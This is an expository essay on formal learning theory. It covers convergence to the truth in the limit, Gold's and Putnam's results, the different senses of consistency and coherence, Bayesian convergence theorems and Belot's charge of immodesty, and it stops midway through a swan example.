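# Convergence to the truth under consistency constraints in formal learning theory

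## Learning in the limit and the meanings of consistency

Formal learning theory studies mathematically which methods for drawing conclusions from data will reach the right answer as the data accumulate. It took shape in the 1960s, drawing on philosophy, mathematical logic and computer science. A learning theorist looks for a rule that fixes what to conclude after every possible run of observations, and for a proof that following the rule eventually leads to the truth. A philosopher of induction may instead ask how strongly a hundred black ravens support the claim that all ravens are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, last revised by Oliver Schulte in June 2026) describes learning theory as means-ends analysis, which looks for the best method for a given question and goal rather than a universal method.

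Learning theorists have found that following seemingly obvious rules of reasoning can limit which problems a learner can solve. Two such rules are to abandon a hypothesis once the data refute it and to keep probabilities in line with the probability axioms. An idealised reasoner who sees every logical consequence at once can follow the first rule and still solve every problem it could solve otherwise, but a computer program that follows it will fail on some problems that programs breaking the rule can solve.

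### Ravens, data streams and learners

An ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines one raven after another, forever. She records B for a black raven and W for a raven of any other colour. A *data stream* is an infinite sequence of these observations, such as BBWBB…, and at any time she has seen only a finite beginning of it. If ε is a stream, ε|n is its first n entries. A *hypothesis* is any claim whose truth the complete stream would determine, so we can treat it as the set of streams on which it is true. "All ravens are black" is the set whose only member is BBBB…, and "some raven is not black" is the set of all other streams. The hypotheses concern only the ravens she examines. Her background knowledge, which she takes for granted at the outset, is also a set of streams, the ones she regards as possible.

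A *learner* is a rule δ that takes each finite sequence of data to a conjecture, or to "?" for no opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*, a supplement to Schulte's entry, states this definition in symbols. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, compares the learner to a black box, since the definition ignores how the learner reaches its conjecture. A learner can therefore be a scientist, a computer program, or a rule that no person or machine could carry out.

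The two standards of success are *learning with certainty* and *convergence in the limit*. A learner learns with certainty if, on every possible stream, it eventually gives one final answer and that answer is right. Convergence in the limit is weaker. The learner may revise its conjecture any finite number of times, provided that on each possible stream there is some n such that δ(ε|n′) is the right hypothesis for every n′ ≥ n. This n may differ from stream to stream, and the learner need not be able to tell when it has reached n.

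No learner can answer with certainty whether all ravens are black. On the stream BBBB…, in which every raven is black, a learner fails if it never gives a final answer or if its final answer is "not all black". If it gives the final answer "all black" after n ravens, it is wrong on the stream that has the same first n ravens followed by a white one.

Schulte's entry compares two learners on a question that is easy to settle in the limit, whether all ravens are black. The bold learner conjectures "all ravens are black" on seeing a first black raven and keeps that conjecture until a raven of another colour appears, then switches permanently to "not all ravens are black". If every raven is black, it is right from the first raven on. If the hundredth raven is the first white one, it is right from the hundredth on. The sceptical learner never goes beyond what the evidence entails, so it gives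 no opinion until a white raven appears. It never makes a mistake, but on the stream BBBB… it never gives an answer, so it does not converge.

The bold learner therefore succeeds on every stream, but on the stream of only black ravens it can never know that it has succeeded, because even after a million black ravens a later one could be white. Schulte quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. No other learner could reliably announce success on this stream either, because doing so would amount to learning with certainty. We can know in advance that the learner will eventually settle on the right answer on every stream, but no single deadline holds for all streams.

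### Which questions have answers in the limit

A hypothesis is *refutable* if, on every stream where it is false, some finite stretch of the data contradicts it. It is *verifiable* if, on every stream where it is true, some finite stretch of the data entails it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, and its negation is verifiable but not refutable. "The third raven is black" is both. A learner can settle with certainty whether a hypothesis is true exactly when the hypothesis is both refutable and verifiable, by waiting for data that entail or contradict it. Whether a hypothesis is refutable or verifiable also depends on background knowledge. An ornithologist who knows that there are only fifty ravens, and that each will eventually turn up, can verify that they are all black.

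Refutability in this sense is stricter than the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory conflict with some possible observation. The claim "the first raven is black and some later raven is not" meets Popper's requirement, because a white first raven would contradict it. But it is not refutable in the stricter sense, because it is false on the stream BBBB… and no finite number of black ravens contradicts it.

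A learner can settle some questions in the limit even though no finite amount of data could refute either answer. Suppose the ornithologist turns to swans and knows that either all but finitely many are white or all but finitely many are black. After a hundred white swans and fifty black ones, either colour could still be the exception. A *conservative* learner, one that never drops a conjecture until the data contradict it, cannot solve this problem. Once it conjectures "nearly all white", it will never switch, because no finite number of black swans contradicts that conjecture. A learner that switches whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour solves it, because the exceptions run out and the true majority's share eventually stays above 70%. Learning theorists call a requirement *restrictive* when some learner of a given kind can solve a problem that no learner of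 that kind can solve while obeying the requirement. Conservatism is therefore restrictive, even for ideal learners.

Schulte's entry cites the philosopher Kevin Kelly's 1996 book for the general theorem. Suppose there are finitely or countably many hypotheses, of which exactly one is true on each possible stream. Then some learner converges to the truth on every possible stream if and only if each hypothesis is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses. "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it is equivalent to "no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are, and so on", and each clause is refutable.

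For the first half of the proof, suppose that every hypothesis H is such a disjunction. We list the refutable clauses of all the hypotheses together as R₁, R₂, R₃, …. The learner finds the first clause that the data have not yet contradicted and conjectures the hypothesis it belongs to. On any stream some clause is true; let Rₖ be the first true one. The finitely many clauses before it are false and refutable, so the data eventually contradict them all. From then on the learner stays with Rₖ and hence with the true hypothesis. This procedure is called *learning by enumeration*.

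For the converse, suppose that a learner δ converges to the truth on every stream. For each hypothesis H and each number n, consider the claim that δ conjectures H at every observation from n onwards. This claim is refutable, because if it is false, δ conjectures something else at observation n or later, and the data up to that point contradict the claim. Since δ settles on H on exactly the streams where H is true, H is true exactly when the claim holds for some n. So H is a countable disjunction of refutable claims.

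The first half of the proof also shows that every solvable problem has a solution that respects the data at every stage. Learning by enumeration is such a solution, because the learner never conjectures a hypothesis whose clauses are all contradicted by the data. But the proof does not show that a program could carry out this solution, because it assumes that the learner can tell at each step whether the data contradict a given clause.

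The theorem also implies that no learner, however powerful, can answer some questions correctly in the limit. One example is whether finitely or infinitely many ravens are white, given no background knowledge. An adversary shows the learner black ravens until it conjectures "finitely many". A successful learner must eventually do so, because a stream that continued in black would contain only finitely many white ravens. The adversary then shows one white raven, returns to black ones until the learner conjectures "finitely many" again, and repeats this cycle forever. The resulting stream contains infinitely many white ravens, but the learner conjectures "finitely many" infinitely often and so never converges to the truth.

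### Putnam, Gold and learning from positive examples

The idea of success in the limit predates its mathematical treatment. Schulte names Charles Sanders Peirce and Hans Reichenbach as forerunners. Peirce held that science would find the truth in the limit of inquiry, and Reichenbach defended induction as a way of converging on probabilities. Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam developed the idea into a general framework. In a 1963 essay, he attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to compute degrees of confirmation, using a diagonal argument against any computable rule of that kind. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) examined what a machine can decide if it may revise its answers. The paper followed a New York University report of June 1961 with almost the same title. E. Mark Gold had arrived at the same notion independently, and his paper *Limiting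 recursion* (Gold, 1965) appears directly before Putnam's in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold counts a problem as solved in the limit if an algorithm produces an endless sequence of guesses that, from some finite point on, are all correct and all the same.

Gold's other founding paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, began as a RAND Corporation memorandum in 1964 and appeared in a journal in 1967. In it, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner has to identify which language from a known class it is being shown. The data may consist of positive examples only, in which case the learner is never told that a string is not a sentence. The stream then contains all and only the sentences of the language, each at least once, in any order and with any repetitions.

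Gold proved that under these conditions no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Suppose some learner could, and let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be the sentences of the infinite language. We present a₁ repeatedly until the learner conjectures {a₁}, which it must eventually do because a₁a₁a₁… is a stream for that language. We then present a₂ repeatedly until it conjectures {a₁, a₂}, which it must also do because repeating a₂ forever would complete a stream for {a₁, a₂}. We continue with a₃ and so on. The complete stream contains every sentence of the infinite language and no others, yet the learner never stops moving from one finite language to another. It therefore fails to identify the infinite language, which contradicts the assumption.

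The proof places no limit on the learner's computing power, so the obstacle lies in the data, and negative examples remove it. If each string is labelled as belonging to the language or not, the learner can conjecture the infinite language until a label contradicts it, and from then on conjecture the set of all strings so far labelled as sentences. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, credit Gold with starting the line of work they survey. Many cognitive scientists have taken the theorem as a precise form of the argument that children need innate knowledge to learn language, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what exactly it shows.

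### What a program can settle

A *computable learner* is a learner whose every output a program can compute in finite time. This condition is restrictive, even though people and machines satisfy it, because there are well-defined problems that no program can solve in general. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

If a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input, we could use it to build another program, D. Given the text of any program p, D runs H to check whether p stops when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it doesn't, and runs forever if H outputs that it stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. A program can still confirm that p stops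 by running p until it does, but no program can detect every case in which p never stops.

Logicians classify arithmetical statements by the quantifiers in front of a checkable fact, meaning a fact about particular numbers that a program can test in finite time. A *Π1 statement* has the form "for every n, a checkable fact holds". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example, because a program can test any one even number by trying all the pairs. A *Π2 statement* has the form "for every n there is an m such that a checkable fact holds". The twin prime conjecture is an example, because it amounts to the claim that for every n there is a prime m greater than n such that m + 2 is also prime.

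The sensible question is whether a program can settle every statement of a given form. It makes little sense to ask this about a single such statement. For twin primes, either the program that only prints "true" or the one that only prints "false" is right, whether or not anyone can tell which.

A program can settle with certainty every statement that has no unbounded quantifier in front, such as "97 is prime". No program can do this for all Π1 statements. "Program p never stops on input x" is itself a Π1 statement (for every n, p is still running after n steps), so a program that settled all of them would solve the halting problem. In the limit, Π1 statements are no harder than "all ravens are black". The program answers "true", checks n = 0, 1, 2, …, and changes its answer to "false" if it finds a counterexample, so it changes its answer at most once. If the statement is true, the program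 is right from the beginning but goes on checking forever. Putnam observes of such procedures that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

No program can meet even this standard for all Π2 statements, and the proof adapts the argument for the halting problem. Suppose a program G, given any Π2 statement, produces an endless sequence of guesses that settles on the truth. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program p and runs G on the statement "p, run on its own text, prints infinitely many marks". This statement is Π2 because it is true exactly when, for every n, there is a step m by which p has printed n marks. D prints a mark each time G guesses "false" and nothing when G guesses "true". Now suppose D runs on its own text. If G's guesses settle on "true", D prints only finitely many marks and the statement is false. If they settle on "false", D prints marks forever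 and the statement is true. Either way G settles on the wrong answer, so no such G exists.

Putnam's paper shows that a program can decide a property of numbers in the limit if and only if both the property and its negation have the form "there is an a such that for every b a checkable fact holds". This is the theorem about ravens and swans with computation in place of observation, where "there is an a" corresponds to the countable disjunction and "for every b" to the refutable clause. Putnam also showed that a program can keep its changes of mind below a fixed number, the same for all inputs, exactly when the property is a finite combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of properties like "program p stops". Limits can also be nested, so that each guess is itself the limit of other guesses. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved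 that finitely many nested limits are enough for any function definable in arithmetic. But a program that has to produce an actual guess at each step cannot wait for an inner limit to settle.

### Three things called consistency

A learner is *data-consistent* if it never conjectures a hypothesis that the data seen so far contradict. The bold and sceptical learners are both data-consistent, so a data-consistent learner can still fail to find the truth. The requirement is trivial to meet in the raven example, because a white raven obviously contradicts "all ravens are black". It is harder to meet when the hypothesis is a theory whose predictions must be computed. Whether such a theory contradicts an observation may depend on whether some program ever halts, and a computable learner may be unable to determine this when the observation arrives.

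A learner that assigns probabilities is *coherent* if those probabilities obey the probability axioms, so that a hypothesis and its negation add up to 1 and nothing is more probable than what follows from it. It would be incoherent to give "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.6 and "the next ten ravens are black" a probability of 0.5. Convergence also needs a slightly different definition for such learners. One version, which Schulte reports from Putnam's study of Carnap, requires the probability of the true generalisation to stay above ½ from some point on, and a stronger version requires it to come arbitrarily close to 1. Coherence does not guarantee either. A learner that starts by giving "all ravens are black" a probability of 0 and then updates by the standard Bayesian rule, conditioning on what it observes, is coherent but will keep that probability at 0 however many black ravens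 it sees. The same rule does ensure data-consistency, since it sends the probability of a contradicted hypothesis to 0 at once.

Statisticians call a method *statistically consistent* if its chance of giving the right answer approaches 100% as the sample grows. If the question is whether a coin is fair, this means that for any actual bias and any threshold below 100%, there is a sample size beyond which the chance of a correct verdict stays above the threshold. This is the counterpart of convergence in the limit for random data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the terminology unfortunate, because a philosophical reader will think of freedom from contradiction. Random data rarely contradict a statistical hypothesis. Even a million tails in a row are logically compatible with a coin that has a 90% chance of heads. Schulte describes a rule that reports a 100% chance of heads for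 the first thousand tosses, whatever the coin does, and the observed frequency from then on. The rule is statistically consistent, although if a tail comes up early, it keeps reporting a value that gave that tail no chance of occurring until the thousandth toss. The word "consistent" is therefore best qualified wherever more than one of these notions is being discussed.

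## The case for consistency at every stage

If the data contradict a hypothesis, the hypothesis is false. An ornithologist who has seen a white raven and still conjectures that all ravens are black is certainly wrong, and she could work this out from her own notes. Later observations cannot make her conjecture true, because the white raven will still be in the record. This argument for data-consistency applies at every stage of inquiry.

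Probabilities need a different argument because an observation rarely shows that a probability between 0 and 1 was wrong. Defenders of coherence argue that incoherent probabilities have a defect the learner could find before seeing any data.

### Betting and accuracy

Suppose the ornithologist holds the incoherent probabilities mentioned earlier, 0.6 for "all ravens are black" and 0.5 for "the next ten ravens are black". Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting argument between the world wars, treated a probability as a fair price. She will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if all ravens are black, and sell for 50 cents a ticket worth $1 if the next ten are. After these trades she is down 10 cents. If all ravens are black, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If the next ten are black but a later one is white, she owes a dollar and receives nothing. If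 one of the next ten is white, neither ticket pays. She loses at least 10 cents in every case. Some finite set of bets can guarantee a loss like this if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

The betting argument may not matter to a learner who never bets, and nobody could ever collect on a bet that all ravens are black, because no finite number of ravens establishes it. The accuracy argument therefore measures distance from the truth instead of money. A true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0, and the ornithologist's score is the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and these values, so a lower score is better. She gives probability 0.6 to "all ravens are black" and 0.5 to "the next ten ravens are black". Changing both to 0.55 would bring her closer to the truth in every case. Her score would fall from 0.41 to 0.405 if all ravens are black, from 0.61 to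 0.505 if the next ten are black but not all ravens are, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if one of the next ten is white.

We can see why this always works by plotting her two probabilities as a point in the plane. The three possible combinations of truth values are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent pairs of probabilities are the points in that triangle. Moving from any point outside the triangle to the nearest point in it shortens the distance to all three corners, but any move from a point in the triangle lengthens the distance to at least one corner.

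A further betting argument supports *conditioning*, the standard Bayesian rule for changing probabilities. After learning E, the new probability of H is the old probability of "H and E" divided by the old probability of E. Suppose a learner gives E a probability of 0.5 and "H and E" a probability of 0.3. Conditioning on E would give H a probability of 0.6, but she plans to adopt 0.5 instead. Today she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if E and H are both true and refunds her money if E is false. She will also pay 5 cents for a second ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true. If E is false, she gets her 60 cents back but loses the 5 cents she paid for the second ticket. If E is true, she collects 10 cents and sells the first ticket at her new price of 50 cents, which also leaves her 5 cents down.

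In *Unprincipled* (2023), the philosopher Gordon Belot states the resulting Bayesian position as three requirements. A learner should start with probabilities that obey the axioms, give positive probability to every piece of evidence she might receive, and update by conditioning. The arguments for this position assume that the learner knows which combinations of truth values are possible. A learner who doesn't know that one claim follows from another cannot tell that her betting prices guarantee a loss.

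### Minimal changes of belief

Some defenders of consistency work with plain beliefs instead of probabilities. Suppose someone believes that all ravens are black and that the bird in the next room is a raven, and then learns that the bird is white. She has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but logic does not determine which. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed conditions that any rational revision should meet, now called the AGM postulates after their initials.

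Under these postulates, her new beliefs must include the new information and everything that follows from her beliefs. They must be consistent unless the information is contradictory, and they must not depend on its wording. If the information is compatible with what she already believes, she adds it, draws the consequences, and changes nothing else. Under the remaining postulates, if B is compatible with what she believes after learning A, then learning A and B together should leave her with the same beliefs as learning A and then adding B.

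A learner can meet all these conditions by ranking the possible worlds by plausibility before any data arrive. After each observation, it believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds consistent with the data. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) calls this procedure AGM conditioning.

### Why data-consistency costs an ideal learner nothing

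If a learner δ converges to the truth on every possible stream but sometimes conjectures hypotheses that the data contradict, we can turn it into a data-consistent learner δ′. We list the hypotheses in a fixed order. When δ's conjecture is consistent with the data, δ′ makes the same one. Otherwise, δ′ conjectures the first hypothesis on the list that is consistent with the data. Such a hypothesis always exists, because one hypothesis on the list is true.

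The method δ′ still converges. On any stream, δ conjectures the true hypothesis H from some observation n onwards. The data never contradict H, so δ′ never replaces it and also conjectures H from n onwards.

The modified learner δ′ differs from δ only where δ is certainly wrong, so it is right whenever δ is right and may converge to the truth sooner. An ideal learner therefore cannot solve more problems or converge sooner by violating data-consistency.

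Coherence is harder to add afterwards, because it concerns how all of a learner's probabilities fit together. The easiest case is a finite or countable list of hypotheses, each of which predicts the entire stream. Suppose the ornithologist knows that exactly one of three patterns holds: every raven is black (H₁), every second raven is white (H₂), or every third raven is white (H₃). She assigns them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and H₃ is true. The table compares learning by enumeration, which always conjectures the first hypothesis that fits the data, with Bayesian conditioning.

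| Data so far | Hypotheses that fit | Conjecture by enumeration | Probabilities of H₁, H₂, H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H₁, H₂, H₃ | H₁ | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| B | H₁, H₂, H₃ | H₁ | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| BB | H₁, H₃ | H₁ | 0.86, 0, 0.14 |
| BBW | H₃ | H₃ | 0, 0, 1 |

The second raven rules out H₂, and conditioning divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7, so that they again add up to 1. The third raven rules out H₁.

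If the list is infinite, the probability of the true hypothesis may never reach 1, but it comes arbitrarily close. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.1. Since the initial probabilities add up to 1, some finite set of hypotheses accounts for all but 0.001 of the total. The data eventually contradict every false hypothesis in that set. From then on, the probability of the true one is at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 0.99. The same reasoning works for any number smaller than 0.001, provided the learner initially gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

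Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes Bayesian learning on such a list as a quantitative version of learning by enumeration. The initial probabilities order the hypotheses and determine how confident the learner becomes. An enumerator predicts the next raven correctly from some point on, and a Bayesian also becomes nearly certain of those predictions. These guarantees hold for ideal learners, but programs that learn by enumeration fail on some problems that other programs can solve.

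### Can a coherent learner match every reliable method?

Most hypotheses leave much of the stream unspecified. "Some raven is not black" is true on uncountably many streams, and no learner can give each of them a positive probability. A Bayesian learner can still solve the raven problem with a well-chosen *prior*, its set of starting probabilities. For example, it can put half its probability on the all-black stream and spread the other half as if a fair coin decided each raven's colour. After n black ravens, the probability that all ravens are black is 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is 0.97 for n = 5. A single white raven reduces this probability to 0 permanently, so the learner converges to the truth on every stream.

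John Earman conjectured in 1992 that such a prior always exists, so that a reliable Bayesian can solve any problem that some reliable method can solve. In *Objectively reliable subjective probabilities*, Juhl (1996) proved a "Bayesian Completeness Theorem" that confirms the conjecture for a broad class of problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proof covers problems with two possible observations, such as a green or a blue emerald, and the general case is still open. Juhl wanted the theorem to support a restriction on priors that coherence alone does not impose. He argues that if some method is sure to find the truth in a given situation, a Bayesian ought to use a prior that is also sure to find it, where one exists.

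Baltag and colleagues settled the question for plain beliefs by proving that AGM conditioning from a suitable plausibility order can solve every solvable problem. An AGM learner can succeed in the swan example because it can believe something more specific than either answer, even though it keeps its beliefs as long as the data allow, like the conservative learner that failed there. Suppose it ranks worlds with fewer exceptions as more plausible. After a hundred white swans and fifty black ones, it believes that every remaining swan is white. The next black swan contradicts this, so it revises its belief to allow for fifty-one exceptions. If the black swans come to outnumber the white ones, it switches to "nearly all black". Once all the true exceptions have appeared and the other colour is ahead, its answer is correct and never changes again.

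This example reflects a general result of theirs, also reported in the encyclopedia, that a problem is solvable in the limit exactly when each answer divides into countably many mutually exclusive claims, each combining a verifiable part with a refutable part. "Exactly fifty swans are black" is such a claim, since it combines "at least fifty" with "at most fifty".

The theorem about AGM conditioning, however, relies on plausibility orders that may have no most plausible world, only an endless series of more plausible ones. For example, a learner trying to identify a whole number might find every number more plausible than the one before it. Under Baltag and colleagues' definition, it believes any claim that holds from some point in the order onwards. It therefore believes that the number is not 0, not 1, and so on for every whole number. Any finite number of these beliefs could be true together,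 but they could not all be true. So an AGM learner that solves every solvable problem may have to accept beliefs that are jointly impossible, even though each is compatible with the data.

### A coherent learner is certain that it will converge

Bayesians also have a convergence theorem, which goes back to the mathematicians Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob and needs no special choice of prior. For any hypothesis about the stream, a Bayesian gives probability 1 to the claim that their own probability for that hypothesis will converge to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem requires *countable additivity*, which means the probability of a countable disjunction of mutually exclusive claims is the sum of their probabilities.

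To prove this, let H be the hypothesis. Countable additivity ensures that, for some finite n, there is a claim E about the first n observations that has a probability below 0.0001 of differing from H in truth value. Let D be the claim that E and H differ in truth value. After n observations, the learner knows whether E is true. From then on, its probability for H differs from the truth value of E by no more than its current probability for D.

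The learner must consider it less than 1% likely that its probability for D will later climb to 0.01. D has a probability of at least 0.01 on the streams where the climb happens, so if the climb were at least 1% likely, D's initial probability would be at least 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and it is lower than that. The learner is therefore about 99% sure that, from n onwards, its probability for H will stay within 0.01 of H's truth value. We can bring this figure as close to 100% as we like by using smaller numbers in place of 0.0001 and 0.01, so the learner's probability that it will converge must be exactly 1.

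David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about agreement between learners in 1962. Zaffora Blando explains its role in the debate over subjective Bayesianism in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*. Subjective Bayesians hold that coherence is the only rational requirement on a prior, and critics object that this makes science a matter of personal opinion. Blackwell and Dubins showed that differences of opinion can shrink with shared evidence. If every claim to which Ann gives positive probability also has positive probability for Bob, then Ann is certain that Bob's probabilities will come arbitrarily close to hers as they see the same data.

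### Belot's charge of immodesty

Certainty that one will converge is not the same as converging. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the convergence theorem is a liability for Bayesians, because it forbids them to doubt their own success even on problems where failure is the normal outcome. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

One such problem is whether finitely or infinitely many ravens are white. No learner can solve it on every stream, as the adversary in the previous section showed. Belot makes a stronger claim about learners he calls open-minded. A learner is open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some further observations would put its probability for "finitely many" at ½ or higher and others would put it below ½.

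Belot measures how common failure is with a topological notion of size, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding any finite run of observations to a growing record, forever. A set of streams is *meagre*, or negligibly small, if the second player can keep the resulting stream out of it whatever the first player does. A property is *typical* if the streams that lack it form a meagre set. Against an open-minded learner, the second player can respond at each turn by adding ravens until the learner's probability for "finitely many" reaches ½, and then adding more until it drops below ½. The learner wavers forever on the resulting stream. Failure is therefore typical for every open-minded learner, yet each of these learners assigns probability 0 to its own failure.

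Learners that are not open-minded fail as well. Belot proves that, for every prior, any finite run of data has some continuation on which the learner fails. Adjusting the prior to handle some of these streams creates failures on others. Non-Bayesian methods face the same difficulty, so Belot objects to the Bayesian's certainty of success rather than to the failure itself. A scientist could reasonably choose the best method available and still suspect that it will fail, but a Bayesian with a countably additive prior cannot coherently suspect this.

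Belot rejects two replies a Bayesian might make. The first is that the streams on which a learner fails are far-fetched sceptical scenarios. Belot answers that observation eventually rules out every false stream in this problem. The second is that rational learners should not be open-minded about such questions. He thinks this unreasonable for, say, a physical system that may be either periodic or chaotic, since a chaotic system can imitate a periodic one for a very long time. He adds a related problem that affects every prior. A Bayesian who forecasts snow each day is certain that the forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run, both on days when the forecast probability of snow is at least one half and on the other days, but on typical streams they do not.

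Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject the topological standard itself, arguing that it would force learners to hold extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can add black ravens until they make up 99% of the record, then white ones until they make up 99%, and so on, so the proportion of black ravens never settles down on a typical stream. A learner who was nearly certain of seeing a typical stream would therefore have to be nearly certain that frequencies have no limits. This is a good reason not to read "typical" as "probable", but it does not fully answer Belot, who asks only that Bayesians be allowed some doubt about their own convergence. Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard of modesty, on which scientists with rival opinions should let new evidence resolve their disputes, and they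 use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to explain how evidence can do this.

Other Bayesians give up countable additivity. Elga (2016) points out in *Bayesian Humility* that the convergence theorem then no longer applies, so a learner can coherently have even extreme doubts about their own convergence. For example, a learner could consider two possibilities equally likely. In the first, a fair coin decides the colour of each raven. In the second, every finite sequence of colours has the same probability as it would with the coin, but it is certain that only finitely many ravens are white. Each infinite sequence with finitely many white ravens has probability 0, but without countable additivity their total probability can still be 1. No observation favours either possibility, so the learner's probability for "finitely many" stays at ½ forever, and the learner knows this in advance. *Obligation,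 Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, by Nielsen and Stewart, also defends modest probabilities against Belot's charge. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that both proposals allow a learner to become practically certain of a falsehood, with no way to tell this from becoming certain of a truth.

How far the charge applies depends on the problem. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems on which Bayesian convergence is typical, but also proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems on which it is not. On the simple raven question, a learner with the half-and-half prior converges on every stream, so its certainty is justified. But a Bayesian learner is just as certain on the unsolvable question about infinitely many white ravens, so its certainty cannot help it tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

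### When the data are random

When the hypotheses assign chances to observations, the standard of success is statistical consistency. A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the learner's probability concentrates ever more tightly around it with chance 1. Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian gives probability 1 to the set of hypotheses at which their prior is consistent. As with the ravens, this set might be small by any other measure. For example, if someone begins certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads, their prior is consistent only at one-third.

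David Freedman showed in 1963 that if a process has finitely many possible outcomes, like tossing a coin or rolling a die, a prior is consistent everywhere as long as it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis, however small. This condition no longer suffices if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the number of particles that hit a detector in a second. For any two hypotheses about the chances, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but becomes ever more certain of the second when the first is true. Closeness here constrains only finitely many outcomes at a time, so a hypothesis can be close to the truth on the common outcomes and still fit the data badly because of the rare ones.

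In 1965 Freedman showed that most priors that cover every neighbourhood, in the topological sense of "most", are consistent only at a meagre set of hypotheses. But Belot notes that some priors are consistent everywhere for this problem, so a statistician can avoid the failure by choosing the prior carefully.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, identify particular hypotheses to which a computable Bayesian will converge. Their standard for convergence is stricter than usual. For every set of hypotheses in a certain class of open sets that a program can describe, the learner's probability must go to 1 if the truth lies in the set and to 0 if it lies outside. They prove that a computable prior meets this standard at every *Schnorr random* hypothesis, provided a program can estimate the truth from the data roughly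 as observed frequencies estimate a coin's bias. A hypothesis is Schnorr random if no program can single it out with a sequence of open sets that all contain it, where the nth set has a computable prior probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.

Convergence can fail at hypotheses that are not Schnorr random, such as a coin whose chance of heads is exactly ½ when the learner's prior is uniform over all possible biases. This hypothesis is not Schnorr random because a program can enclose ½ in ever shorter intervals. As the tosses accumulate, the learner's probability concentrates around ½, but its probability that the bias is *greater* than ½ never converges, because small surpluses of heads and tails keep moving it up and down. For processes with infinitely many outcomes, Huttegger and colleagues also prove an effective version of Freedman's theorem. It implies that some computable priors converge at every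 Schnorr random hypothesis but fail at some hypothesis whose chances a program can compute.

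## The case for putting convergence first

The arguments for coherence apply to a learner whatever it is trying to find out, which makes coherence what Immanuel Kant called a *categorical imperative*, a command we ought to obey regardless of our aims. A *hypothetical imperative* only describes how to get something we want. "Take the early train", for example, is good advice only for someone who wants to arrive by noon. Schulte's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes learning theory as the study of hypothetical imperatives for inquiry, where the aim is a correct answer. Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour, Kevin Kelly and Schulte developed the view that a rule of method is justified by helping inquirers reach the truth. Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, as PhilArchive summarises it, proposes that a scientist's method should be certain to reach the truth eventually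 if the scientist's background assumptions are correct.

Putting convergence first requires few premises. Someone who wants to know whether all ravens are black already has a reason to avoid rules that would keep her from finding out. She doesn't need to believe that nature is uniform, since learning theorists grant the sceptic that the next raven could always be white. She can also assess a rule before seeing any data, because a proof of convergence covers every data stream she regards as possible. When a categorical rule prevents her from reaching the truth, its defenders have the harder task of explaining why someone who wants the truth should obey it. According to Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Putnam criticised Carnap's degrees of confirmation because they were not the best means of converging to the truth.

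To test a proposed norm, we ask whether it is restrictive. Popper's advice to adopt a bold generalisation and keep it until a counterexample appears solves the raven problem, so the goal of convergence supports the norm there. On other problems the same advice prevents success. A norm may also be compatible with both success and failure, as data-consistency is for an ideal learner. In that case we can choose a learner that obeys the norm and succeeds. The result of the test also depends on who must follow the norm, since data-consistency restricts programs but not ideal learners. For this reason, Kelly, Schulte and Juhl (1997), in *Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, treat uncertainty about the data and limits on computation within one framework.

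### Ten black swans

Suppose, as before, that either all but finitely many swans are black or all but finitely many are white. Suppose the first ten swans are black and every later one is white. A conservative learner that conjectures "nearly all black" after the first ten is wrong forever, since no finite number of white swans contradicts that conjecture.

The learner that switches above 70% starts with the same conjecture. After 23 white swans, 23 of the 33 swans are white, or 69.7%. The 24th white swan brings the share to 24 out of 34, or 70.6%, and the learner switches to "nearly all white".

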